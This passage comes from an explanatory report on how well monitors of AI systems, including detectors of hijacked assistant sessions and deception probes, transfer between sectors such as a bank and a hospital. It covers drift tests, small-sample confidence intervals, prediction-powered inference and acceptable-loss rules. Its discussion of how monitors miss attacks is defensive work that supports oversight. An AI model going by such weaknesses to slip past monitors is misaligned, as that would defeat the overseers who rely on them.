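2. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to label the anchors correctly while contradicting the model's own predictions on a new, unlabelled batch.
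3. It measures how badly the retrained model does on the anchors.
4. It compares the result with the results for batches known to be normal, and raises an alert if the new one is unusually low.

A low error on the anchors is a warning that the model may be facing unfamiliar cases. The model is confident on familiar cases for the same reasons that it labels the anchors correctly, so forcing it to change its answers on those cases makes it label the anchors less accurately. It is already unsure about unfamiliar cases, so it can change those answers without affecting the anchors.

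Across 14 data sets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and was less likely to raise alerts about harmless ones. The supporting theory is weaker than the results. The proof that anchor error falls requires a very large shift, and its condition failed on all ten data sets where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. They also used data they knew had shifted to choose one setting for the main comparison, so their mathematical limit on false alarms doesn't cover those results. A hospital would have to fix its settings before it saw any shifted data.

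*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the errors of the model being monitored, then uses those estimates to recognise harmful shifts. If the second model learned from the errors of the bank's model, though, it is itself a monitor that has to work in a new sector. It might have learned that the bank's model makes mistakes on large payments, which would not help it predict where a model will make mistakes on patient records.

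*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if a model's expected loss rises too far above its level under normal conditions. A hospital that adopted this definition would still have to choose whose normal conditions to use. If it used the bank's, the model's loss at the hospital might be too high from the first day, but if it used its own, the alarm would never go off for a model that had always done badly there.

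Finally, a developer can recreate the change on data whose labels are known. For example, if a hospital finds that patients' ages are missing from a third of its records, it could delete the ages from a third of its old labelled records, rerun the model and count the extra mistakes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) recreates changes in the population separately from faults in the software that prepares the data. In experiments with real data and simulated faults, separating the two generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

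### Failures that the monitored signals don't show

An AI system can also start to fail when its inputs have not changed. Suppose a law firm uses an AI assistant to check contracts, and a court rules that a common clause is no longer enforceable. The next week's contracts look like the previous week's, but the assistant now approves some that it should flag. The same inputs now have different correct answers, as with the bank and the hospital that had different rules on night access, so neither a drift test nor the label-free methods above can detect the problem. The firm needs someone to follow court decisions and relabel a few contracts.

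An assistant's confidence is no more reliable as a signal. DataEval describes a test that raises an alert when a classifier becomes less certain of its predictions. The test ignores changes that don't affect the predictions, such as slightly different lighting, but it misses cases where the classifier is confident and wrong.

Language models can fail in this way during a single conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn conversations where they had to track a budget, a set of warehouses, a laboratory procedure or a project schedule. Each turn described new events and asked a question with an exact answer. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results when it could see the whole conversation.

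| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency: repeated attempts give the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: reasoning steps don't contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability: repeated attempts have similar wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell almost to zero, while the other signals fell much less or rose. Şenol's explanation is that a model can adopt a wrong version of the facts and then reason from it coherently every time. When the model received a correct summary of the current facts at each turn, its accuracy was 0.65 over the last 80 turns, so harder questions were not the main cause of the drop.

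Most of the loss came within the first twenty turns, before a detector could collect a reference period from the same conversation. In a further experiment, Şenol prevented this early collapse by supplying the summaries, then made the questions harder partway through. The alarm thresholds were set on GPT-4o-mini. A detector based on coherence caught the change in only 5 of 18 conversations with GPT-4o-mini, and in 5 and 8 of 18 with the two other models. A detector based on accuracy, which needs the correct answers, raised no false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations with GPT-4o-mini but three in 12 with Llama-3 70B. The experiment varied the model but not the kind of task, so it does not directly measure a move between sectors. The tasks were also too easy for a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, and newer models may not collapse so early.

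Combining conversations makes a fall in accuracy easier to detect. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy started at 80%. With data from one conversation, a detector had an 80% chance of catching a fall in time only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points. With six conversations, it had the same chance of catching a 20-point fall, and with 18, a 10-point fall. A hospital would therefore learn more from monitoring many sessions together than from monitoring each one separately, provided it can check some of the answers.

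### Text features that don't predict quality

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any features of a model's answers indicate poor quality in every field. It uses "drift" to mean the distance between a model's answer and an expert's answer, not a change over time. Forty-seven people gave a total of 29,140 ratings to ten language models' answers to 62 questions, which covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge.

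The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from simple features, such as how similar an answer was to the expert's in meaning, vocabulary and length. They trained on five domains and tested on the sixth. They measured the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for predictions worse than that.

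| Domain left out | R² |
|---|---|
| Safety | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 |
| Conversation | 0.03 |
| Coding | −0.04 |
| Reasoning | −0.19 |
| Professional knowledge | −0.19 |

The features did no better without a change of domain, so these figures do not show a failure of transfer. When training and test questions came from all six domains, R² ranged from −0.54 to −0.02, depending on the type of prediction model, so the features had almost no predictive power to lose when moved to another domain. Aledhari and colleagues suggest that safety was an exception because answers there contain recognisable phrases, such as refusals.

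They also report that a simpler prediction transferred well, but their results are little evidence of this. Two of the ten models had much better ratings than the other eight, and the features assigned answers to the right group with 76% to 86% accuracy in the domain left out. Always choosing the larger group would be right 80% of the time. A developer who monitored such features for drift would detect changes in the style of the answers, but probably not in their quality.

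### Fraud detectors moved between payment companies

A hospital that can't rely on drift alerts to show harm needs labelled cases, and a study of fraud detection shows how much such cases can help even within one sector. *Evaluating Transfer Learning Methods on Real-World Data Streams*, by Pereira, Bono and colleagues, uses payment records from four financial institutions, each with about five million payments over 41 weeks. The research comes from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and the University of Porto. The detectors are anomaly detectors because they judge single payments, but the experiment also tracks how their performance changes as new data arrive.

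In each of 64 experiments, the researchers treated one institution as a new customer with no history. Labels arrived four weeks after each payment because banks often learn of fraud only when their customers complain. The researchers retrained the detectors every two weeks and measured the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Detectors trained only on labelled payments from the other institutions performed steadily, but detectors trained on the new institution's labels, with or without the other institutions' data, did better as soon as those labels became available. The best of these improved by about four percentage points with each update. One detector without local labels had adapted to the new institution's unlabelled payments, which are also the only data a drift detector has, but it did no better than the others without local labels.

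The advantage of local labels usually appeared about six weeks after the new institution joined, though in one experiment it took 12 weeks. Until then, only a transferred detector was available, and a drift test could at least have shown that the new payments looked different.

The results changed when Pereira and colleagues repeated the exercise with a public dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications. The dataset has no separate institutions, so they created four by drawing applications similar to a randomly chosen one and altering some of the features. Detectors trained only on the other "institutions" did about as well as those that also had local labels. Detectors trained only on local labels started worse and needed several updates to catch up.

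The target gap was clear between real institutions but close to zero between artificial ones. Some of Abbasi and colleagues' agent monitors similarly worked in new domains of one collection but failed on another collection. A supplier that divides its own data into artificial sectors may wrongly conclude that it does not need a customer's labels.

Fraud rates also varied widely within this one sector, from 0.01% to 0.4% of payments depending on the institution. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, even a detector that caught every fraud would have a precision of about 29% at the institution with the highest fraud rate and about 1% at the one with the lowest.

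## What a small test sample can and cannot show

A hospital that adopts a bank's monitor needs its own labelled sessions, and hijacked ones are the hardest to find. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, staff must label about 1,000 randomly chosen sessions to find 20 of them. At 0.2%, they must label about 10,000. Expert labels can also be expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a collection of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, or about $3,900 each.

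Reviewing only the alerts would be quicker, but it can't reveal the attacks the monitor missed. Staff could instead stage attacks on a test copy of the assistant. That would supply plenty of bad cases, though real attackers may attack in other ways.

The detection rate depends only on the bad cases, and the false-alarm rate only on the good ones. A test of 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, therefore gives no more information about the detection rate than those 20 sessions alone.

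### Intervals for the two rates

Suppose the monitor catches 17 of the hospital's 20 hijacked sessions, a detection rate of 85%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With p for the observed rate and n for the number of cases, the textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the formula gives a range of 69% to 101%, but a detection rate cannot exceed 100%. If the monitor had caught all 20, the formula would give 100% with no uncertainty. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent cases follow a normal curve, and 20 cases are too few. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language-model tests with many questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, though, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of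 the time even with 100 cases. The bootstrap, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the test cases, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

They recommend the Wilson interval instead. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a monitor catches 17 of 20 test attacks, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate is 64% to 95%. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every detection rate as equally likely gives the same range to the nearest percentage point. The monitor could therefore miss as few as one attack in twenty or more than one in three.

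A test with no errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If a monitor misses a share m of all attacks, the chance that it misses none of 30 is (1 − m)³⁰, which is 5% when m is 9.5%. So after 30 attacks with no misses, the miss rate may still be about 10%. In general, after n cases without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

The same rule applies to false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the hospital needs about 300 normal sessions with no alerts, or 473 with only one alert. A good monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would still fail the 300-session test 78% of the time, because it would raise at least one alert.

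The hospital should decide which kind of case to label next based on what it wants to know. Suppose it also tests 100 normal sessions and the monitor flags four. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is then 1.6% to 9.8%. At a base rate of 2%, the observed rates give a precision of 30%. Raising the detection rate from the bottom of its interval to the top increases precision only from 25% to 33%, but doing the same with the false-alarm rate reduces precision from 53% to 15%. If the hospital is worried about its staff's workload, it should therefore label more normal sessions, which are easy to find. To learn more about how many attacks it is missing, it needs to label more hijacked sessions.

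### The margin of error of an AUROC

For an AUROC of A measured on B bad cases and G good ones, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (B − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (G − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (B × G) )

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random bad cases both score higher than one random good case, and Q₂ approximates the chance that one random bad case scores higher than two random good ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. The table shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows.

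| Bad cases, with as many good ones | Interval if 85% of bad cases are caught | Margin on an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% to 95% | ±0.14 |
| 100 | 77% to 91% | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 79% to 89% | ±0.04 |

A test with 20 bad cases and 980 good ones has a margin of error of ±0.12, and adding more good cases, however many, would barely reduce it. A test with 200 of each would be three times as precise, even though it has fewer cases in total.

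In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report that one of their deception probes had an AUROC of 0.818 on a set of 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, with a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.93. On a set with 371 of each, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.554, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.60. They calculated the intervals by bootstrap, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives nearly identical ones.

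The two intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The smaller set resembles the probe's training data, because its honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the instructions before them differ. In the larger set, the answers also differ. A developer who had tested only on the smaller set would have estimated an AUROC of 0.70 or more and been wrong about the larger one. A confidence interval describes what to expect from more cases of the same kind, so even a narrow interval calculated at the bank doesn't show how well the monitor will work at the hospital.

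Bajwa and Poesio also left out the detection rate at 1% false alarms for every set with fewer than 100 good cases. With 27 good cases, one false alarm already makes the false alarm rate 3.7%.

### Cases that are not independent

All these formulas assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the hospital's 20 hijacked sessions come from four attack templates, with five sessions each. If the monitor recognises a template, it will probably catch all five. For clusters of m cases whose results have a correlation of ρ within a cluster, n cases are worth about

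n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 sessions are worth fewer than seven, and the interval for the 85% detection rate widens to about 47% to 97%.

When the correlation is unknown, it can be estimated from the data. With s for each case's score and s̄ for the average, Miller uses

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different cases in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this made the standard error of one real score 3.05 times as large. The 9,622 questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. With few clusters, this correction isn't enough. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

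Published error bars are often too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 paper by Messing found that the standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Remedies are available in a software library for clustered and paired comparisons, and *evalci* (2026), which describes the library, says that every statistical routine in it is decades old.

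AI agents add another source of variation, because the same agent can behave differently each time it does the same task. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran a financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions without changing its setup. A language model marked the answers against 149 criteria. The agent met 105 to 123 of them, depending on the run, and 15 to 28 criteria changed from pass to fail or the reverse between one run and the next.

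If each failed criterion counts as a bad case, this unchanged agent produced 26 bad cases in one run and 44 in another, which are base rates of 17% and 30%. Someone comparing one run at a bank with one at a hospital could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the sector. The textbook formula, which treats the 149 criteria as independent, gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The seven pass rates varied more than that, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, even though the questions never changed. This is probably because one mistake in an answer can fail several criteria at once.

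Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces this variation but cannot eliminate it. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. More repetitions can reduce it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A hospital with five hijacked tasks gains something from running each of them ten times, but its result still depends on which five tasks it has.

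### Choosing settings on too few cases

Developers also use labelled cases to choose a monitor's settings, and a small sample can lead them to the wrong choice. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025), in *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, studied synthetic conversations in which a stranger makes a professional offer and may later ask for personal information. Their drift detector compares each message with normal ones to try to find where the conversation shifts. Its balanced score is the average of two shares. The first is the share of conversations with a shift in which the detector raised an alarm at the first request for personal information or up to two messages later. The second is the share of conversations without a shift in which it raised no alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

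| Settings chosen on | Tested on | Balanced score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 conversations | 360 others | 0.486 | 0.428 to 0.543 |
| 320 conversations, in five-fold cross-validation | All 400 in turn | 0.715 | 0.656 to 0.770 |

Only seven of the 40 conversations had no shift. If a setting raised false alarms in two of those seven, the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate would run from 8% to 64%, so the developer could hardly tell a good setting from a bad one. In cross-validation, the developer based each choice of setting on about 67 conversations without a shift. The extra data also gave the detector more examples of normal messages, so better settings may not explain the whole gain.

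The interval around 0.486 reflects only the uncertainty from the 360 test conversations. It doesn't account for how a different 40 tuning conversations might have led to better or worse settings. A supplier that tunes a monitor on a few dozen hospital sessions can therefore report a narrow interval from a large test and still get a very different score after tuning it on another few dozen.

The finance study had a similar problem. Galeone and colleagues used an automatic tool that proposed one change to the agent at a time and kept it if the pass rate rose by at least one percentage point in a single run. In one round, the tool kept a change after the agent passed seven more criteria, although two consecutive runs of the unchanged agent had also differed by seven. The final version scored 14 points higher on the questions used to choose the changes. On nine new questions, it gained 1.5 points,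 with an interval from −5.3 to +7.2.

Those nine questions were enough to show a larger effect. When the tool was used to cut costs instead, the agent's cost on them fell to 34% of the original, with an interval of 22% to 58%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they come from a bootstrap over only nine questions, but the saving is so large that a somewhat wider interval would still show it.

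### Two monitors on the same cases

A comparison is more precise if both monitors score the same cases, because an unusually hard set of cases then lowers both scores. For monitors with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, and a correlation of ρ between their results on the same case,

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

If one monitor catches 85% of 200 hijacked sessions and another catches 75% of a separate 200, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is ±7.8 points. If both monitors are tested on the same 200 sessions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is ±5.6 points.

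The target gap is easier to measure than the source drop because the bank's monitor and a locally trained one can both score the same hospital sessions. The source drop compares bank sessions with hospital sessions, which can't be paired. Suppose a monitor's AUROC is 0.90 at the bank and 0.80 at the hospital. With 20 bad and 20 good cases in each place, the source drop is 0.10 ± 0.17, which is consistent with no loss. With 200 of each, it is 0.10 ± 0.05.

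For small samples, McNemar's exact test compares two monitors using only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the monitors are equally good, each such case is equally likely to favour either one. If one monitor catches five attacks that the other misses, and misses none that the other catches, the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06. With six such attacks, it is 0.03. So at the usual 5% significance level, the test can't show that a monitor that catches 18 of 20 hijacked sessions is better than one that catches 13.

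Finding no significant difference between two monitors in a small test is weak evidence that they are equally good. Şenol and colleagues compared ten language models with a combination of three conventional classifiers at detecting fraudulent conversations. None of the ten differed significantly from the classifiers on 360 conversations, but all ten were significantly worse on 1,000 others. The larger sample only partly explains this change, because the classifiers had also received ten times as many training labels by the second test.

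### Many pairs of sectors at once

A transfer matrix for six sectors contains 30 moves from one sector to another, and some will look good or bad by luck. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.60 for every move, and each test has 20 bad and 20 good cases. If the tests are independent, the best of the 30 will score about 0.78 on average and the worst about 0.42. A supplier could then announce that its monitor transfers well from law to science, and a researcher could propose a reason for it, even though the true AUROC is the same for every move.

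In Vaddi and Vaddi's study of hallucination neurons, each cell of each model's matrix is based on 26 to 264 test cases. With 26 cases split evenly, a monitor that guesses at random will score between 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests. With 264, the range is 0.43 to 0.57. An uneven split makes both ranges wider.

The Bonferroni correction, described earlier for drift detectors, is one way to allow for the number of tests. Holm's method is equally strict with the smallest p-value but slightly less strict with each one after it. For m tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is instead designed to keep the expected share of findings that are false below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m,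 and counts the first k as findings.

Vaddi and Vaddi applied the last method to 60 tests of monitors in their original domains, and 57 remained significant. They did not report this correction for the individual moves between domains, which a buyer would want to know about.

### Estimating performance from confidence

A hospital with few labelled sessions may hope to estimate a monitor's performance from its many unlabelled ones. Some monitors give each session a probability of being hijacked. Suppose such a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 sessions, and the average probability is 60% for the flagged sessions and 2% for the other 900. If the probabilities are right, about 60 of the flagged sessions and 18 of the others are hijacked. The estimated precision is then 60%, and the estimated detection rate is 60/78, or 77%.

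The method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 60% of the hospital's sessions with a score of 60% really are hijacked. A new sector can easily break this assumption. Abbasi and colleagues saw the log-odds for good sessions rise by 6.5 with unfamiliar tools. That rise turns a probability of 0.1% into 40%, and the hospital would conclude that it was under constant attack. The probabilities can also be wrong when all the inputs are familiar. In the earlier example of night access to records, a monitor that had learned the bank's figure would estimate its precision at the hospital as 30%, when it is really 1%.

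Many researchers instead estimate accuracy by averaging the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen answer. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022) examines how class imbalance affects this estimate. The imbalance is extreme for most monitors, so a monitor that never raised an alert would still have high accuracy. Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would therefore be of little use to the hospital.

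*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory et al., 2021) uses the change in a model's average confidence between the old data and the new to predict the change in its accuracy. On several difficult image collections, this reduced prediction error by more than 46% compared with other methods. In the same study, common measures of the distance between two data sets, including the maximum mean discrepancy used in drift tests, did not predict accuracy reliably.

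Importance weighting instead reuses the bank's labelled sessions. If PDF files appear in 10% of the bank's sessions and 40% of the hospital's, each of the bank's PDF sessions counts as four sessions and each of its other sessions as two thirds of one. Leest and colleagues note that this relies on the common assumption that the link between a case's features and its correct label stays the same. The method also fails if the hospital's sessions contain something the bank's never did, because there is nothing to reweight. And if the bank has only three hijacked sessions with PDF files, the result will depend heavily on those three, however large the rest of the sample is.

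*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes the assumption somewhat by allowing the share of bad cases and a few features to change together. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating accuracy works in general without some knowledge of the classifier or the shift. A hospital can use these estimates to decide where to look first, but it needs some labels to check them.

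### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones and uses the human labels to measure the machine's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the machine produces its labels. For an average, such as the share of alerts that are correct, the estimate is

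average machine label on the unlabelled cases + average of (human label − machine label) on the labelled cases

With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, its standard error is

√( variance of the machine labels / N + variance of (human − machine) / n )

Suppose a language model reads 2,000 of the hospital's alerts and judges 40% of them correct. Staff and the model then both check 200 other alerts, chosen at random from the same period. The model judges 84 of these correct (42%), and the staff judge 60 correct (30%). The correction is therefore −12 percentage points, which lowers the estimated precision from 40% to 28%.

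| Method | Estimated precision | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 40% | Unknown, because of its bias |
| 200 human labels alone | 30% | ±6.4 points |
| Both, if they disagree on 32 of the 200 alerts | 28% | ±5.7 points |
| Both, if they disagree on only 10 | About 29% | ±3.7 points |

The third row is a modest improvement over human labels alone. With the better language model in the last row, the 200 human labels are as useful as nearly 600 would be on their own.

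A poor language model could make the interval wider than human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every machine label by a number λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. The tuned version is essentially never worse than either. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

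However, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives two conditions for the guarantee, that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution and that the machine labeller was not trained on either set. A hospital would violate the first condition if it used the bank's 200 human labels to save money. The correction would then measure the language model's errors on bank alerts, and there is no reason to expect the same errors on clinical alerts. The hospital would violate the second condition if it refined the language model's instructions until its answers matched those 200 labels, because the model's errors on those cases would then understate its errors elsewhere. Staff must also select at random which alerts they check, because a correction based on alerts that look interesting applies only to such alerts.

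The method is less helpful for estimating the detection rate, because that requires finding attacks that raised no alert. If 0.3% of the sessions without an alert are hijacked, a random sample of 200 of them will contain no hijacked sessions 55% of the time. The human labels then can't be used to check whether the language model recognises missed attacks, and an interval based on the central limit theorem will be far too narrow.

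The hospital can get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by choosing which sessions to label. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes how to use a model to select the most informative cases and still get valid intervals. For example, staff could check one in five of the sessions just below the alert threshold and one in a hundred of the rest. Each session from the first group then counts five times and each from the second a hundred times, so that the result still represents all sessions. The interval is valid even if the monitor's scores are poor, but how much narrower it gets depends on those scores. If an unfamiliar kind of attack gets very low scores, staff will rarely select one, and each one they do select will count as a hundred missed attacks. The interval will then be very wide, and only more labels can narrow it.

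## How much loss is acceptable

After a hospital measures how much worse the bank's monitor does on the hospital's sessions, it has to decide whether the loss matters. That depends on what the hospital would do without the monitor and on the consequences of the monitor's mistakes. The tolerance is the largest loss that a user decides in advance to accept.

### Four ways to set a limit

Suppose the monitor's AUROC is 0.95 at the bank and 0.87 at the hospital, with negligible sampling error in both figures. The hospital has 1,000 sessions a day, 20 of them hijacked, and its staff can review 20 alerts a day. If the scores follow normal curves like those in the earlier invented example, a threshold that produces 20 alerts a day catches 50% of the attacks when the AUROC is 0.95 and 28% when it is 0.87.

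| Kind of limit | The hospital's rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | AUROC of at least 0.85 | 0.87 | Accept |
| Maximum drop from the source | AUROC at most 0.05 below the bank's | 0.08 below | Reject |
| Best available alternative | AUROC no lower than a prompted monitor's 0.82 | 0.87 | Accept |
| Expected harm and workload | At most 12 missed attacks a day, with 20 alerts | 14 missed | Reject |

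All four rules are reasonable, and other monitors would pass and fail different ones. A monitor that scored 0.72 at the bank and 0.70 at the hospital would stay within the limit on the drop but score below the floor.

A maximum drop limits how far a monitor's score can fall from its score in the original sector. This favours monitors that scored poorly there and makes it harder for monitors moved to a more difficult sector to pass. A floor, which sets a minimum score in the new sector, avoids both problems but may be unattainable, for example if even a monitor trained in that sector would score only 0.80.

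Comparing the monitor with the best alternative fits the decision the hospital faces. But if the only alternative is no monitor, almost any monitor that ranks sessions better than chance will look acceptable, and staff who trust a weak monitor may stop checking sessions themselves. A limit on alerts and missed attacks comes closest to what the hospital cares about, but applying it requires an estimate of the base rate of attacks, which a new user may not have.

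### One percentage for every sector

A rule such as "no monitor may lose more than 10%" is ambiguous, because a supplier could truthfully report the same loss in several ways. The fall from 0.95 to 0.87 is 8.4% of the original score and 18% of the margin over chance. The share of pairs that the monitor ranks wrongly rises from 5% to 13%, an increase of 160%.

A single, well-defined percentage would still have advantages. Buyers could compare products and write the limit into contracts, a clinic without a statistician could use it, and suppliers could not choose a limit after seeing their results. But most of these benefits come from publishing the limit in advance and don't require every sector to have the same one.

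The argument against a single limit for all sectors is that the same loss can matter much more in one sector than in another. Suppose a monitor's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6%. A clinic with 50 normal sessions a day would get about three false alarms a day instead of one every two days. A bank with 100,000 normal sessions a day would get 6,000 instead of 1,000. The clinic might hardly notice the increase, but the bank would need many more staff to review the alarms.

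A common procedure for setting the acceptable loss therefore makes more sense than a common percentage. Before testing, each user would state which measure they will use, how much loss they will accept and why. A regulator could add a default limit for users who have no reason to choose another.

### The cost of misses and false alarms

One way to justify a tolerance is to estimate what errors cost:

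expected cost = missed attacks × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones at both a bank and a hospital. If each has 10,000 sessions, 200 of them hijacked, the monitor misses 40 hijacked sessions and raises 490 false alarms at each site.

At the bank, a missed attack costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $20 of an analyst's time. At the hospital, a missed attack costs $3,000, and an alert holds back a message until someone has checked it. Most of these delays are harmless, but one in 500 delays a treatment and causes harm that the hospital values at $600,000, so the average false alarm costs $1,200.

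| | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, 200 successful attacks | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| With the monitor: 40 missed attacks | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| With the monitor: 490 false alarms | $9,800 | $588,000 |
| Total with the monitor | $89,800 | $708,000 |

The same error rates save the bank $310,200 and leave the hospital $108,000 worse off than with no monitor. In general, a monitor is better than none if

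r / f > (1 − b) / b × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

where r is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate. The monitor's ratio r/f is 16. The bank needs a ratio above 0.49, and the hospital needs one above 19.6.

The calculation also shows how much loss the bank can accept. Without the monitor, its best option is to have analysts review every session, which would cost $196,000 for the 9,800 normal ones. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the monitor is cheaper as long as it catches more than about 53% of attacks, so the bank could accept a 26-percentage-point drop in the detection rate. The hospital can't accept any loss, because even at a detection rate of 80%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.1% for the monitor to break even.

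The hospital could instead let messages through and review the alerts afterwards, in which case a false alarm would cost perhaps $20. If late review prevented only half the harm of a detected attack, the total cost would be about $370,000, well below the $600,000 cost of having no monitor. How much loss is acceptable therefore depends on how the monitor is used as well as on the sector.

This method is weak because people disagree about the costs and a total doesn't show who bears them. The bank mostly pays for its own errors, but at the hospital, patients suffer when treatment is delayed. In this example, false alarms delay about one treatment in every 10,000 sessions, or one every ten days. A hospital might refuse to accept that, however low the total cost, and set a separate limit on delays.

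### Showing that a loss is small

Suppose the monitor is known to catch 85% of attacks at the bank, and the hospital tests it on 20 hijacked sessions. It catches 15, or 75%. If the true rate were still 85%, a result this low would occur by chance 17% of the time, so the drop is not statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the detection rate at the hospital runs from 53% to 89%, so the true loss could be more than 30 points.

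Failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that the drop is small. A supplier who only had to avoid a significant result would have a reason to test as few cases as possible, because small tests rarely produce significant results.

Non-inferiority testing reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the loss is too large until the data show otherwise. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. The hospital would set the largest loss it could tolerate, then accept the monitor only if the confidence interval excluded any larger loss. With a tolerance of five percentage points and a one-sided error rate of 5%, the lower confidence limit for the monitor's detection rate at the hospital would have to be above 80%.

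A result of 84% from 400 hijacked sessions passes because its lower limit is about 81%. The same result from 100 sessions fails because its lower limit is about 77%. With 4,000 sessions, a rate of 82% would pass even though it is significantly lower than the bank's 85%, because the test would show that the loss is within the tolerance.

If the hospital's true detection rate p equals the bank's, the number of hijacked sessions it needs is about

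(1.645 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / tolerance²

Here 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of accepting a monitor whose loss equals the tolerance, and 0.84 gives a monitor with no loss an 80% chance of passing (80% power). The table uses p = 85%.

| Tolerance | Hijacked sessions needed | Random sessions to label at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 79 | About 4,000 |
| 5 points | 315 | About 16,000 |
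| 2 points | 1,971 | About 99,000 |

These figures are optimistic. If the monitor catches 83% of attacks at the hospital, a loss well within the five-point tolerance, it needs to be tested on about 970 hijacked sessions to have the same chance of passing. If the bank's rate is also estimated from a sample, each site needs about 630 hijacked sessions, even if the monitor does equally well at both.

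Many hospitals could not collect 315 real attacks even over several years. They could stage attacks, share labelled cases with other hospitals, or choose a wider tolerance if they can accept the larger loss. A hospital that picks ten points because it has 79 cases is choosing how many attacks it may miss based on its sample size.

Losses can add up when a monitor is moved more than once. If a clinic accepts a monitor that performs up to five points worse than it did at the bank, and a hospital then accepts a further drop of up to five points, the total loss could reach ten points even though each test was sound. Every new user should therefore compare the monitor's performance with the same original reference.

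### A test that can run indefinitely

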